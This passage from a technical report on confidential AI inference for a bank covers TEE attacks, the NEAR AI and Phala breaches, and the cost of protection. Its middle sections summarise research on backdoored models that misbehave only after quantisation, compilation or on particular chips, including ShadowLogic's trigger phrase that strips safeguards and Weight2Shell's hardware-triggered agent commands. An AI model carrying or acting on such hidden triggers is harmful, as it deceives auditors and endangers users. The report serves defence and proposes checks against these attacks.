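Published accounts give different impressions of how hard the attack is. *Intra-handshake.fail* (Sardar, 2026) stresses that it requires no physical access. But the Cocos AI attack depends on extracting the private key that the protected guest uses for TLS. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28509*, an attacker might get this key through physical access, a side channel, or a flaw in the processor's speculative execution.

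These statements are compatible because the attacker doesn't need to physically tamper with the hardware but still has to get a secret out of the guest. The attack therefore worsens an existing leak rather than creating one. Someone who obtains one key can impersonate the protected machine to clients who think they have checked it.

Phala uses this to defend a similar design in its own software. It argues that if someone has extracted a key from a protected guest, the right response is to stop accepting that guest's measurements rather than bind evidence to each session. That response works only after somebody notices the theft. Binding evidence to each session could limit the damage until then, so Sardar's position is safer for a bank.

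CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) counts 11 published entries, two of them scored 9.1, but several of the 11 describe the same flaw in different products or databases. Sardar also compares the scores with those of other attacks on confidential computing. TEE.fail has no score in that comparison, but the chip makers had declared physical attacks out of scope, so the missing score is little indication of how much harm it can do.

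Sardar recommends attesting after the handshake, when the key for the data exists and the evidence can refer to it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the subject. Sardar (2026) describes it as the organisation's first to include formal analysis in its charter.

Van Lare proposes instead that the owner check each protected machine first, give a secret only to those that pass, and let them use it to set up their connections. Anjuna sells this design. Van Lare argues that an impostor running identical software would never get the secret because it couldn't pass attestation. That seems too strong, since identical software on a genuine processor in the wrong building might well pass, and a machine with forged evidence would too. The method also needs a list of approved machines.

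Relaying threatens a client's data more than the model's weights, because an attacker who relays a key release can't decrypt the reply without the guest's private key. For the fraud model, the more likely harm is that the payment application sends card transactions to the wrong server. A sealed guest on IBM Z can avoid much of this risk if the application accepts only a server that holds a private key from the boot image.

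### NEAR AI's breach

NEAR AI runs open language models inside protected guests, so that even its own staff shouldn't be able to read customers' requests. In November 2026 an attacker got into one of those guests without breaking the hardware's protections.

The way in was SGLang, an open-source engine for serving language models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that a flaw in it let the attacker run code on an inference server. On 8 November, the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. From that server they moved into the company's other systems:

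- Behind an old product called Private Chat, they downloaded account details for about 100 users.
- They reached 18 AI agents on an older system without hardware protection, and took chat histories, settings and logs.
- Two customers' access keys were exposed in logs.

NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had reached stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how the intrusion was possible. SGLang has an administrative function for updating a model's weights, which can run code contained in the data it receives. SGLang's developers meant the function to require a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. NEAR AI's proxy, which passes requests to SGLang, should have kept outsiders from reaching such functions, but it also had a flaw. Miller dates the intrusion to between 6 and 8 November.

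The failed assumption was that approved software is safe. The attacker needed only network access to the service, not access to the building or the host. Attestation would have worked normally throughout, because the server had loaded exactly the approved program and configuration, which had no password set. A measurement doesn't show what an intruder later does inside the program.

NEAR AI's models are open, so the weights weren't worth stealing. With a supplier's private model, an attacker running code in the serving engine could probably have copied the weights, since the engine has to hold them in readable form. The attacker might also have altered the running model, which a signature check at startup wouldn't detect.

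NEAR AI replaced credentials, fixed the flaw on all its servers and reported it to SGLang's developers. It now analyses the serving software as rigorously as the protected environment around it. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI* (2026) lists questions the company hadn't answered a day after the report, including which versions of SGLang had the flaw. The browser company Brave runs some of its assistant's chats on NEAR AI's protected servers, and NEAR AI hadn't said whether any went through the affected one.

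After every security fix, the model's owner has to remove the old version's measurements from the key service's policy. Otherwise the service will still accept the old version, and a dishonest host could start it, pass attestation, and exploit the known vulnerability. This step is easy to forget because everything keeps working without it.

### Phala's server without its protection

Phala's case came to light through an industry-wide experiment by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique web links and fake login keys, and watched for anyone who used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that Dragos found attackers inside three companies that run AI models. None of the three knew until Dragos told them.

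OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests on to many such companies, then removed three of them. It didn't name them, but its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) links to an incident report from Phala. Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of the three.

Miller traced the breach at Phala, which sells only hardware-protected AI services, to a server running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also needed to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected environment. Miller thinks the hardware would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that production traffic was passing through software Phala had left in a development mode.

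This time the false assumption was that the protection was on. The attacker needed access to Phala's ordinary systems but no special skill with processors. Attestation can reveal such a bypass only if the client checks the evidence before sending data and refuses development settings. Phala's *Private Inference* tells customers that "the trust decision is client-side", meaning that they can check the evidence themselves. But most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, and many of the people who sent prompts that way probably never saw any evidence.

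The blog Unmitigated Risk describes how Apple publishes every production version of its private cloud software in a public log, and how its devices connect only to servers whose measurements match the log. The user therefore doesn't have to decide whether to connect. A bank can build the same kind of check into its payment application, so that a server in the wrong mode gets no transactions. A failed check then appears as an outage, which somebody will investigate.

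Phala plans to add a startup check that the GPU's confidential mode is on. According to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), an attacker used a flaw in its cloud management API in June 2026 to change other customers' protected guests. Phala undid the changes and fixed the flaw.

Miller notes that providers with hardware protection handle 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's traffic, so their share of the three removals is striking. But three removals are too few to support a comparison, so they don't show that hardware protection makes a provider less safe.

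### What auditors caught and missed

NEAR AI and Phala publish much of their software so that outsiders can check it, and both build on an open-source project called dstack. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* covered the differences between dstack's development and production versions, which is the right thing to examine given what happened at Phala. However, an audit can't show which version or mode a company will run a year later.

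Miller knows of no other professional audit of this software and no bug bounty that covers it. Volunteers do most of the checking. One of the most thorough is teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI and has reviewed every version of NEAR AI's server software since July 2026. It noted in August that SGLang's administrative functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy protected them from outside access. But it missed the two flaws that the attacker combined, one in the proxy and the other in a function that could run code.

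Reviewers had publicly documented the dangerous condition about three months before the attack, and it was still there in November. Better auditing might have found the missing pieces, but NEAR AI didn't need those pieces in order to set a password.

A flaw in Venice, a service that resells models from both companies, went unnoticed for longer. Venice advertises end-to-end encryption, in which only the user and the protected machine can read a conversation. A researcher known as KTibow found that the key for encrypting the answers travelled outside the encrypted part of the message. An insider at Venice could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without noticing the flaw. Miller did one of those reviews himself, which makes his account of the problem more credible.

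Paid professional audits can find many problems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 in Meta's service, which uses AMD and NVIDIA hardware. Eight of them could have let an attacker bypass the service's privacy guarantees. Cure53 (2026) tested ExpressVPN's protected AI service, including its cryptography, key management and underlying infrastructure. A bank that buys such a service should ask for an audit of this scope and for evidence that the audited version and settings are the ones in use.

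### Locked rooms and rented ones

How much each failure matters depends on who owns the data centre and who owns the model.

| Failure | Company's own locked data centre | Rented data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Tapped memory | Minor for the company's own model, serious for a supplier's | Serious for valuable weights, and dependent on the provider's staff and guards |
| Forged evidence | Serious if the key service accepts any genuine machine | The same |
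| Connection to the wrong machine | Minor if applications accept only a few known machines | Moderate, because the provider controls the network and has many similar machines |
| Flawed serving software | Serious, though fewer people can reach it | Serious, especially if the service faces the internet |
| Protection switched off | Serious, and easy to miss if no outsider checks | Serious unless the customer's software checks every connection |

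For a bank running its own fraud model in its own machine room, memory tapping should be one of the least pressing threats. An employee who can open the mainframe and also control its operating system has easier ways to cause harm, and locked doors, cameras and colleagues make tapping the memory risky.

The same room protects a supplier much less. If the bank runs the supplier's model, the hardware is supposed to keep the bank out, and the bank has all the time and privacy it needs to attach a $1,000 device. The supplier has to rely on contracts, inspections and the bank's reputation, or keep its most valuable models off the bank's premises. A large cloud provider might be a safer host for the supplier, since it has less interest in any one model and more to lose from a scandal.

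In a rented data centre, the customer should find out who can enter the building and whether the key service can restrict keys to particular machines. These questions matter more with a small hosting company than with a large one, and most in networks that let anyone contribute a server, which Chuang and colleagues mainly had in mind.

Flawed software and disabled protection deserve the most attention in either place. There seem to be no public reports of criminals using TEE.fail or the relay attack, but attackers exploited serving software at NEAR AI and an unprotected server at Phala within a few months of each other, without needing a laboratory. A bank can reduce the risk by letting only the payment application connect to the model's guest, removing administrative functions that the model doesn't need, and having the application refuse any server that can't produce current evidence.

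The bank can also use fake data to detect leaks. anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) relays Dragos's advice to include fake credentials in requests and treat any use of them as a break-in. For a fraud model, the bank could include a few invented card numbers that exist nowhere else. If anyone tries to pay with one, somebody has read the transactions, even if the attestation checks passed.

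## Whether a verified model stays the same after conversion

A server with a genuine attestation may still be running a model file that the training team never signed. The team signs the files it exports from the cloud, but software usually has to convert them into different files before the mainframe can run them. The converted model nearly always behaves like the original. However, researchers have built models that pass their tests before conversion and misbehave afterwards, so the bank needs some way to check the converted model.

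### What conversion changes

The fraud model can go through four kinds of change on its way to the mainframe:

| Change | What is different afterwards | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| File format | TensorFlow's directory of files becomes one ONNX file | The weights and the calculation |
| Byte order | The bytes within each number are in the opposite order | The value of every number |
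| Precision | Each number has fewer binary digits | The predictions, in nearly all cases |
| Compilation | A description of the calculation becomes machine code for one type of processor | The predictions, apart from tiny rounding differences |

Changing the byte order rearranges the bytes throughout a model's file but doesn't change the model. In the usual 32-bit format, the number 1 is stored as 3F 80 00 00 on IBM Z and as 00 00 80 3F on most cloud machines. If a mainframe program read the cloud machine's bytes without reversing them, it would get about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ instead of 1, and the fraud model would be useless.

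As well as changing the byte order, IBM's deep learning compiler turns the ONNX model into a library of machine code that, according to IBM, runs without the framework that trained the model. The compiler also optimises the model's computation graph, the network of operations that turns an input into a prediction (IBM, 2021). The compiled model may therefore perform a different series of steps from the one in the ONNX file.

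One ONNX file can produce several compiled libraries. According to IBM's setup instructions for z/OS, a bank that wants to use the z17's AI accelerator must compile and serve the model on a z17. To use a z16's accelerator, it can compile on either machine but must serve on the z16. A bank with a z17 in its main data centre and a z16 as a backup may therefore have two libraries for its fraud model, and should test both.

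The compiler runs in a container, either on z/OS or on a separate Linux server. The setup script logs in to that system with an account that can start containers. Someone who took over this account might be able to replace the compiler with their own.

### Why the trainer's signature no longer matches

Each conversion gives the model a new digest, which the earlier signature doesn't cover. The fraud team can sign the ONNX file as well as its TensorFlow files, because it makes both.

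The mainframe compiles the model into a library that the training team never has, so the team can't sign the library. The mainframe can check the team's signature on the model just before compilation to confirm that the compiler received the right one, but it can't use that signature to check the library that serves customers.

The digest can change again even if the model doesn't. IBM released version 5.0.0 of its compiler in June 2025 (IBM, 2025), and recompiling an old model with a new version will probably produce a different library.

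### Why the same calculation can give different answers

Computers store most fractions approximately, in a format called floating point. Because results are rounded, the order in which a program adds numbers can change the answer. The 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits of precision, so it can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the number between them. A program that starts with 16,777,216 and adds 1 twice still gets 16,777,216, because each result rounds back down. If it adds the two ones together first and then adds the 2 to 16,777,216, it gets 16,777,218.

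A model may perform billions of additions, and different processors group them differently to save time, which can change the result. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on two NVIDIA GPUs that used matrix multiplication to add up the squares of 10,000 numbers, all equal to 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but an A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905, an error 16 times as large.

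The two answers differ by slightly less than one millionth. If the fraud model's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bank refused every payment above a fixed score, a difference that size would change about one decision in a million.

Machines can also produce different results for very small numbers. The 32-bit format represents numbers down to 2⁻¹²⁶ with full precision and uses less precise "subnormal" numbers below that. Some systems replace subnormal numbers with zero, usually for speed. Doubling 2⁻¹³⁰ should give 2⁻¹²⁹, or about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁹. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that a server with an A100 returned this result, while a MacBook returned zero. This tiny difference can grow, because later multiplications can make a small nonzero number large but can't change zero.

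These differences rarely matter by accident, but an attacker who controls the weights can adjust them so that a tiny difference switches the model from one behaviour to another.

### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Quantisation reduces the precision of a model's weights so the model needs less memory and runs faster. Different weights can round to the same value. For example, if a quantiser keeps one decimal place, 0.46 and 0.54 both become 0.5. A well-behaved model and a malicious one can therefore become identical after quantisation.

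*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could use quantisation against people who download language models. The published model behaves well and scores highly on benchmarks. When a user quantises it to run on an ordinary computer, it starts to write insecure code, refuse reasonable requests or insert advertising for a particular brand. The user quantises the model with legitimate software and has no reason to suspect an attack.

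Researchers had already done this with small image classifiers, and others have since extended it. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, a 2026 study of related attacks by Wang, Yang and colleagues, cites later work on GGUF, a popular file format for quantised models, and on pruning, which removes the less important weights. A bank that quantises a model from a public hub should therefore treat the quantised version as a new model and repeat its tests.

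### Backdoors that appear after compilation

Quantisation can change a model's behaviour, which is perhaps unsurprising because it noticeably changes the weights. Compilation normally makes much smaller changes. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* whether an official, unmodified compiler could activate a backdoor.

They first defined what it means for a compiled model *C* to be the same as the original *M*:

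- **Semantic equivalence:** *M*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for every possible input *x*, so all the scores match exactly.
- **Decision equivalence:** the highest-scoring label is the same for every possible input, though the scores may differ.
- **Observable decision equivalence:** the highest-scoring label is the same for every input that somebody has tested.

They compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. In all 18 combinations, the scores changed by less than one part in a million, and the labels matched on all 100 test images. The compilers therefore met only the weakest definition of staying the same, which is the only one a bank can check by running examples.

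An attacker can build a model whose compiled version matches the original on ordinary inputs but behaves differently on inputs that contain a trigger. Chen and colleagues built backdoored versions of six image classifiers for the same compilers and hardware. Before compilation, the trigger had almost no effect, and four backdoor detectors rated the models about as normal as clean ones. After compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label in 96.6% to 100% of cases. The two versions agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary images, so a bank that tested its own model by comparing the two versions on past transactions would probably not notice such a backdoor.

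The attack also worked on two text models, and on one image classifier with two more compilers. An attacker can limit it to a particular compiler and type of hardware. One model followed the trigger 99.8% of the time after PyTorch had compiled it for a GPU, but only about as often as chance with the other compilers or on a CPU.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the same weakness in models that nobody had attacked. They took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and searched for images on which a model's two highest scores were nearly tied. If compilation changed the model's prediction for an image, they replaced the less important parts of the image with random values and kept whatever was needed for compilation to change the prediction at least 80% of the time. They found such "natural triggers" in 31 of the models.

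This result shows that two versions of a model no one has tampered with can give different outputs, even if their outputs matched on every test the bank has run, but the risk is limited. The triggers take up a large part of the image, and the researchers had to search for them using the model's weights. A natural trigger also only switches the model between two labels that were already almost tied, so an attacker can't freely choose the outcome.

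### Language models that misbehave when optimised

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Engineers often test a downloaded model in a simple mode before turning on optimisations that make it faster. The researchers prepared seven models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters to misbehave only if the prompt contained a trigger and the optimisation was on.

Each model was tested on four tasks, each with two possible answers: judging a sentence's sentiment, making medical decisions, choosing physical actions, and deciding whether to use software tools.

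| Optimisation | What it mainly changes | Average success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Inductor | Merges operations and generates new code | 85.1% |
| CUDA Graphs | Reduces the delay in starting work on the GPU | 61.7% |
| INT8 quantisation | Reduces numerical precision | 95.4% |
| vLLM, using models prepared for Inductor | Serves the model with different software | 55.3% |

With Inductor turned off, the models still gave the harmless answer to about 89% of prompts with a trigger. An auditor who happened to use the trigger would therefore see some bad answers, but far fewer than the bank's customers would.

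The lower success rates call for some caution because each task had only two answers, so a model that the trigger merely confused might choose the attacker's answer about half the time. Some unmodified models also gave that answer often. These explanations are much less plausible for the Inductor and INT8 results. The vLLM result mainly shows that an attacker who guesses the wrong serving software may still have some success.

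### Backdoors that depend on the chip

A model can also behave differently on two machines without another conversion. Möller and colleagues built backdoors that made a model misclassify one chosen image on one NVIDIA GPU but not on another. They tried three image classifiers on five GPU setups and repeated the attack 100 times for each pair. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time, except for one classifier on two setups that gave bit-identical results. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

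This attack works only for inputs that the attacker chooses in advance. The success rate fell as the researchers added images, and the attack became ineffective with more than four. A criminal might still use it to get one very large payment past a fraud model if they could predict the exact transaction.

Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FloatDoor*, removed this limitation for language models. The chip the model runs on triggers their backdoor, so the input doesn't have to. They first made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model add an invisible character to its replies that identified the platform it was running on. The platforms included several NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPU, and server processors from Amazon and Alibaba. The character was correct in 92% to 99% of replies, depending on which platforms the model had to distinguish.

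They then made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model write insecure code on one target GPU, the A100. The model wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of the test tasks on the A100, compared with 15.7% on an H200, which represented the auditor's machine. The tasks were hard to do securely, so even the comparison model, which lacked the code backdoor, wrote vulnerable code in 11.8% of them. An auditor testing the backdoored model on an H200 would probably judge it slightly prone to writing insecure code and approve it.

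The security company CertiK demonstrated a more dramatic version, which it calls Weight2Shell, in November 2026. It ran the same Qwen weights on an A100 server and a MacBook and sent both the same greeting. The model replied politely on the server, but on the MacBook it produced a request for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to open the Calculator app, and Codex did so. Opening a calculator is harmless, but an agent with wider permissions could run something worse. The Hacker News gives no success rate, so the demonstration is good evidence that the attack is possible but not that it is reliable.

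### Changing the graph instead of the rounding

An attacker who can edit the model's computation graph can change its behavior without exploiting rounding. In *ShadowLogic*, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), of the security company HiddenLayer, added a hidden step to the graphs of language models. When a prompt begins with a chosen phrase, this step changes the model's internal processing and removes its safeguards against harmful content.

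A check that compares only the original weights could miss this attack, because the attack adds a harmful step to the graph. An ONNX file contains the graph, so anyone who handles the file could in principle add such a step. A signature over the whole file would reveal the change if the attacker made it after signing. But if the attacker controls the converter, the harmful step would already be in the file when the team signs it.

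The best time to check a model's graph for changes is before compilation, because the comparison is much harder once the compiler has merged the operations and turned them into machine code. The acceptance test for the small fraud model already compares the model's layers with the agreed design. A language model's graph is too large for a person to check, but a program can compare it with a fresh export from trusted code.

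### What the attacker must control

These attacks need different things to go right:

| Attack | What the attacker must alter | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation backdoors | The full-precision weights | The victim quantises the model in a way the attacker expected |
| Chen and colleagues' compiler backdoor | The weights | Knowledge of the likely compiler, and a way to put the trigger in an input |
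| Wang and colleagues' optimisation backdoor | The weights | A likely optimisation, and a way to put the trigger in a prompt |
| Möller and colleagues' hardware backdoor | The weights | Knowledge of the GPUs, and an input chosen in advance |
| FloatDoor | The weights | Knowledge of the exact model that the victim will use, and access to the target platform and one other |
| Weight2Shell | The weights | An agent with permission to run tools, on the expected type of machine |
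| ShadowLogic | The computation graph | A way to put the trigger phrase at the start of a prompt |

None of them requires access to the mainframe or a modified compiler. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attack, ImpNet, that does use a modified compiler, and a bank has to guard against that separately.

However, the attacker must alter the model before conversion. If the bank trains its own fraud model, signs it immediately and checks the signature just before compiling, an outsider has little opportunity to do so. The remaining risk comes from insiders and the tools the team uses before signing. With a model from a public hub, the publisher could be the attacker, and the signature would still be valid.

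### Signed records of each conversion

A signed conversion record is the simplest way to link the library back to the trainer's signature. For the fraud model's last conversion step, the system that ran the compiler would sign a record of the settings, the target processor, and the digests of the ONNX file, the compiler's container image and the finished library.

The mainframe could then check the model in three steps before serving it:

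1. It computes the library's digest and finds the conversion record with that digest.
2. It checks that an approved compiler service signed the record.
3. It takes the ONNX file's digest from the record and checks that the training team signed a file with that digest.

If someone swaps the library after compilation, the server finds no matching record. If someone gives the compiler the wrong ONNX file, the last check fails. The bank would also need a record for each earlier conversion made after the team signed the model.

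IBM's setup instructions for the z/OS compiler service include no step for recording digests or signing the result. The bank has more control on Linux, where staff can run the compiler from the command line. IBM describes how to download the compiler's image and use it to make the library, and a script that does this could also compute the digests and sign the record.

The main weakness, which Liu and Tsai pointed out, is that the converter's signature doesn't prove that the conversion was faithful. The record also wouldn't protect against Chen and colleagues' attack, in which every step is carried out honestly and every digest is correct.

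### Repeating the conversion or protecting the converter

A bank can rely less on the compiler service by having two teams convert the model on separate machines, using a reproducible build. If the resulting libraries are identical, an attacker could have altered them only by compromising both machines in the same way, or the compiler that both teams used.

This works only if the compiler produces the same output every time it compiles the same model. Many compilers put dates or file locations in their output, which change the digest without changing the behaviour. A bank can test IBM's compiler for this by compiling one model twice and comparing the results. If the only differences are things like dates, the bank may be able to remove them or hold them constant.

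The alternative is attested conversion, in which the compiler runs in a protected guest and the guest signs the result. The bank releases the signing key only after attestation shows that the approved compiler has loaded. On IBM Z, this should in principle work with the Linux version of the compiler in a Secure Execution guest. It wouldn't work for a compiler in z/OS's container environment, which Secure Execution doesn't protect.

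Repeating the conversion is probably the better choice for a small model, since it takes little computing and doesn't depend on hardware keys. Attestation suits a supplier's secret model better, because the supplier may not want a second team to have a copy. Both methods confirm that the intended compiler produced the file, but neither can detect a backdoor that this compiler activates, because two uncompromised machines will activate it in the same way.

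### Testing on the final chip

Only testing the finished library on the type of machine that will serve it can address that problem. Such a test is easy for some backdoors. FloatDoor misbehaves without any trigger, so an auditor with the right GPU doesn't have to search for one. On 50 coding tasks, the auditor would expect about 25 vulnerable answers from the A100 and about eight from the H200.

Backdoors with a trigger are harder to find, and compilation rules out some methods of finding them. Chen and colleagues note that compiled models usually can't compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes in the input. Many trigger inversion methods rely on gradients. A tester who runs these methods on the original model instead may find nothing, as the four detectors did.

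The bank can reuse the merchant search from its acceptance test, running every altered transaction through both the ONNX model and the compiled library. The tester doesn't need to know the correct score, because the two scores should be almost identical. If they differ by much more than rounding normally causes, someone should investigate. This is one of the few tests that conversion makes easier, because with an ordinary backdoor there is no second version to compare. The comparison won't find a backdoor present in both versions or a trigger the search never tries.

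For a language model, the tester should compare next-word probabilities rather than whole replies. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and the rest of the reply may then differ even when nothing is wrong with the model.

The test must also use the same settings as production. If the test machine runs a layer on its ordinary processor and the production machine runs it on the mainframe's accelerator, the bank has tested a slightly different calculation. IBM's *ONNX model conversion* points to instructions for displaying which operations run on the accelerator and which run on the ordinary processor.

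### Disturbing a backdoor without finding it

Backdoors that depend on rounding are delicately balanced, so a small change to the model may disable them. Several studies tried fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on clean data:

| Study | Success before fine-tuning | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Möller and colleagues | At least 94% for most GPU pairs | At most 6% after one training step |
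| Wang and colleagues, with Inductor | About 85% on average | At most 2% |
| Chen and colleagues | About 100% on three models | 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models |

Loose and colleagues found that removing the smallest 10% of the model's weights disabled the version of FloatDoor that marks its platform. Its success rate fell from 100% to below 1%, while the model's benchmark scores changed by less than one percentage point.

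Running a model at higher precision disables some backdoors but not others. Loose and colleagues could also disable their backdoor by running the model in 32-bit precision. But Möller and colleagues built successful backdoors for 32-bit models, and Wang and colleagues' backdoor still worked 77% of the time at higher precision. The results probably differ because changing the precision helps mainly when the attacker didn't expect it. Wang and colleagues' models also started to misbehave with the optimisation turned off, so an ordinary audit would have had a better chance of noticing a problem.

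Fine-tuning is the most promising of these methods for a bank that downloads a model, and many banks would tune the model anyway. But fine-tuning needs clean data, and the bank must sign and test the result as a new model. An attacker who expects fine-tuning may also be able to design a backdoor that survives it. Loose and colleagues left such attackers to future work.

### Mainframe accelerators remain untested

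None of these studies lists an IBM Z processor among its test platforms. *AI Accelerator Support in Onnx-mlir Deep Learning Compiler* describes how developers extended onnx-mlir, the open-source project that IBM's compiler builds on, to generate code for the Telum chip's accelerator. ONNX's *Build and test for Accelerator NNPA* lists numerical tests for that accelerator, which must run on a z16. They cover matrix multiplication and two kinds of layer that suit sequences such as a cardholder's recent payments. Such tests are good at finding ordinary errors, but they aren't designed to find a model built to exploit correct rounding.

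The nearest evidence comes from one of the extra compilers that Chen and colleagues tested. Like IBM's compiler, it is built on a compiler technology called MLIR, and the backdoor worked every time. The test used a different compiler, an ordinary processor and one small image classifier, so it doesn't show that the attack would work on a mainframe, but it does make it unwise to assume that IBM's compiler is immune.

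An attacker would need access to a suitable IBM Z machine to adapt most of these backdoors, so a mainframe is probably a less likely target than a popular GPU. Outsiders need the same access to check a model on the hardware where a bank will run it, and few have it. A bank buying a model could ask the supplier for test results from the compiled version on the same processor generation, and repeat a sample of those tests itself.

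## What hardware protection costs in speed and operation

A protected guest can stop an administrator from copying a compiled model, which testing the model on its final chip can't do. But the protection uses computing time and removes some of the tools that keep a service running. The slowdown is small on ordinary processors and less predictable on GPUs. On IBM Z, losing access to some hardware is a bigger drawback than the slowdown.

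### Llama 2 on Intel processors

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measures how much protection slows down Llama 2, a family of open language models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. The researchers ran the models on two-processor Intel servers directly on the machine, in an ordinary virtual machine, in a TDX guest and in SGX, and recorded throughput (tokens per second) and latency (the wait for the next token). Intel supported the work and supplied hardware, but the team published its code and settings so others can repeat the tests.

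On a single processor, SGX added 4.8% to 6.2% overhead compared with running directly on the machine, and TDX added 5.5% to 10.7%. Part of the TDX overhead comes from virtualization itself. TDX added only 3% to 7% compared with an ordinary virtual machine, which most banks would use anyway.

Memory encryption is the main cause of the slowdown. The processor has to encrypt or decrypt everything that passes between it and the memory chips, so the steps that move the most data slow down the most. TDX also used smaller memory pages instead of the one-gigabyte pages the team had reserved for it, and the extra address lookups slowed processing by another 3% to 5%.

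The overhead shrinks when the processor does more calculation for each piece of data it fetches, as it does when it processes several requests in a batch. With 16-bit weights, the throughput overhead was 7% to 10% for small batches and fell to 2% at a batch size of 64. Longer prompts also reduced the overhead, up to about 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the model had to store and fetch so much information about the prompt that the overhead rose again.

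Spreading a model over both processors raised TDX's overhead to between 12% and 24%, and SGX's reached 230%. The overhead grew because the server encrypts traffic between its processors and Intel's drivers often put data in the wrong processor's memory. The 70-billion-parameter model had to be spread this way because it didn't fit in one processor's memory, and it took longer than the team's target of 200 milliseconds per token, which is roughly human reading speed.

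For a fraud model that answers in 2 milliseconds, a 10% overhead would add 0.2 milliseconds, far less than the 50 to 100 milliseconds that the US bank once lost to its network. But averages can hide occasional long delays. Chrapek and colleagues left about 0.64% of the SGX and TDX measurements out of their latency plots as outliers. Someone chatting with a language model wouldn't notice such delays, but a bank that must score each payment before a deadline should measure them.

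### Why GPU results differ so much

Chrapek and colleagues also rented an NVIDIA H100 and ran the 7-billion-parameter model on it with vLLM, a popular serving program. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 7.5% with small batches and short prompts, and by 4.4% with larger batches and longer prompts. The slowdown occurs because data moving between the processor and the GPU must pass through an encrypted bounce buffer, and each new piece of GPU work takes slightly longer to start. Memory encryption doesn't contribute, because the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory.

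Schambach and colleagues found much higher overhead on the newer H200. They served Llama 3.1 8B from a TDX guest, with prompts and replies of 128 tokens each, and compared it with an ordinary guest whose GPU had confidential mode turned off.

| Measure | Smallest batch or prompt | Largest batch or prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput overhead, batches of 1 to 64 | 62.8% | 35.0% |
| Extra time between tokens, batches of 1 to 64 | 73.9% | 35.2% |
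| Extra wait for the first token, prompts of 32 to 1,024 tokens | 38.3% | 11.2% |

The throughput overheads are probably percentages of the protected server's throughput. That would mean the server lost 38.6% of its normal throughput with single requests and 25.9% with batches of 64. The figures fit together on this reading, whereas a 62.8% loss of normal throughput would have more than doubled the time between tokens.

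Even so, the loss is several times larger than on the H100. Schambach and colleagues attribute it to the same encrypted copying, but they don't explain the difference in size. A likely reason is that their setup used 8-bit weights and NVIDIA's optimised software, so the GPU finished each token sooner and the copying took up a larger share of the time. If copying adds one millisecond per token, the overhead is 10% when a token takes 10 milliseconds but 50% when it takes two. The processors and serving software also differed, so a bank shouldn't assume that the H100's 4% to 8% applies to its own system.

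Hardware protection slows models further when they need several GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for traffic between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 gigabytes per second without protection. NVIDIA's newer GPUs encrypt their memory and the links between GPUs. The team couldn't rent one in confidential mode, but expected the extra encryption to slow it noticeably.

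A CPU is sometimes cheaper than a GPU. Using Google Cloud's spot prices for the Intel machines, Chrapek and colleagues calculated that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a TDX guest when it handled few requests at once. The costs were equal at a batch size of 128, and the GPU also compared better on longer prompts. These prices will change, but a bank with a small language model and occasional requests may not need a GPU.

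### From overhead to extra servers

Suppose a bank needs 15,000 tokens per second at its busiest time, and one unprotected server produces 500, so the bank needs 30 servers. If protection removes a fraction *f* of each server's throughput, the bank needs 15,000 / (500 × (1 − *f*)) servers, rounded up.

| Measured case | Throughput lost | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 30 |
| H100, large batches and long prompts | 4.4% | 32 |
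| H100, small batches and short prompts | 7.5% | 33 |
| H200, batches of 64 | 25.9% | 41 |
| H200, single requests | 38.6% | 49 |

The example keeps the unprotected speed at 500 to isolate the effect of protection, although real servers are much slower when handling one request at a time. Chrapek and colleagues price an H100 at about $30,000, so three more would cost about $90,000, plus the servers to hold them. The cost of 11 or 19 more could change the decision. A bank with spare capacity may not have to buy any. If its unprotected servers peak at 70% of capacity, they could absorb even the 25.9% loss, though with little room left for growth.

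### Running a protected guest on IBM Z

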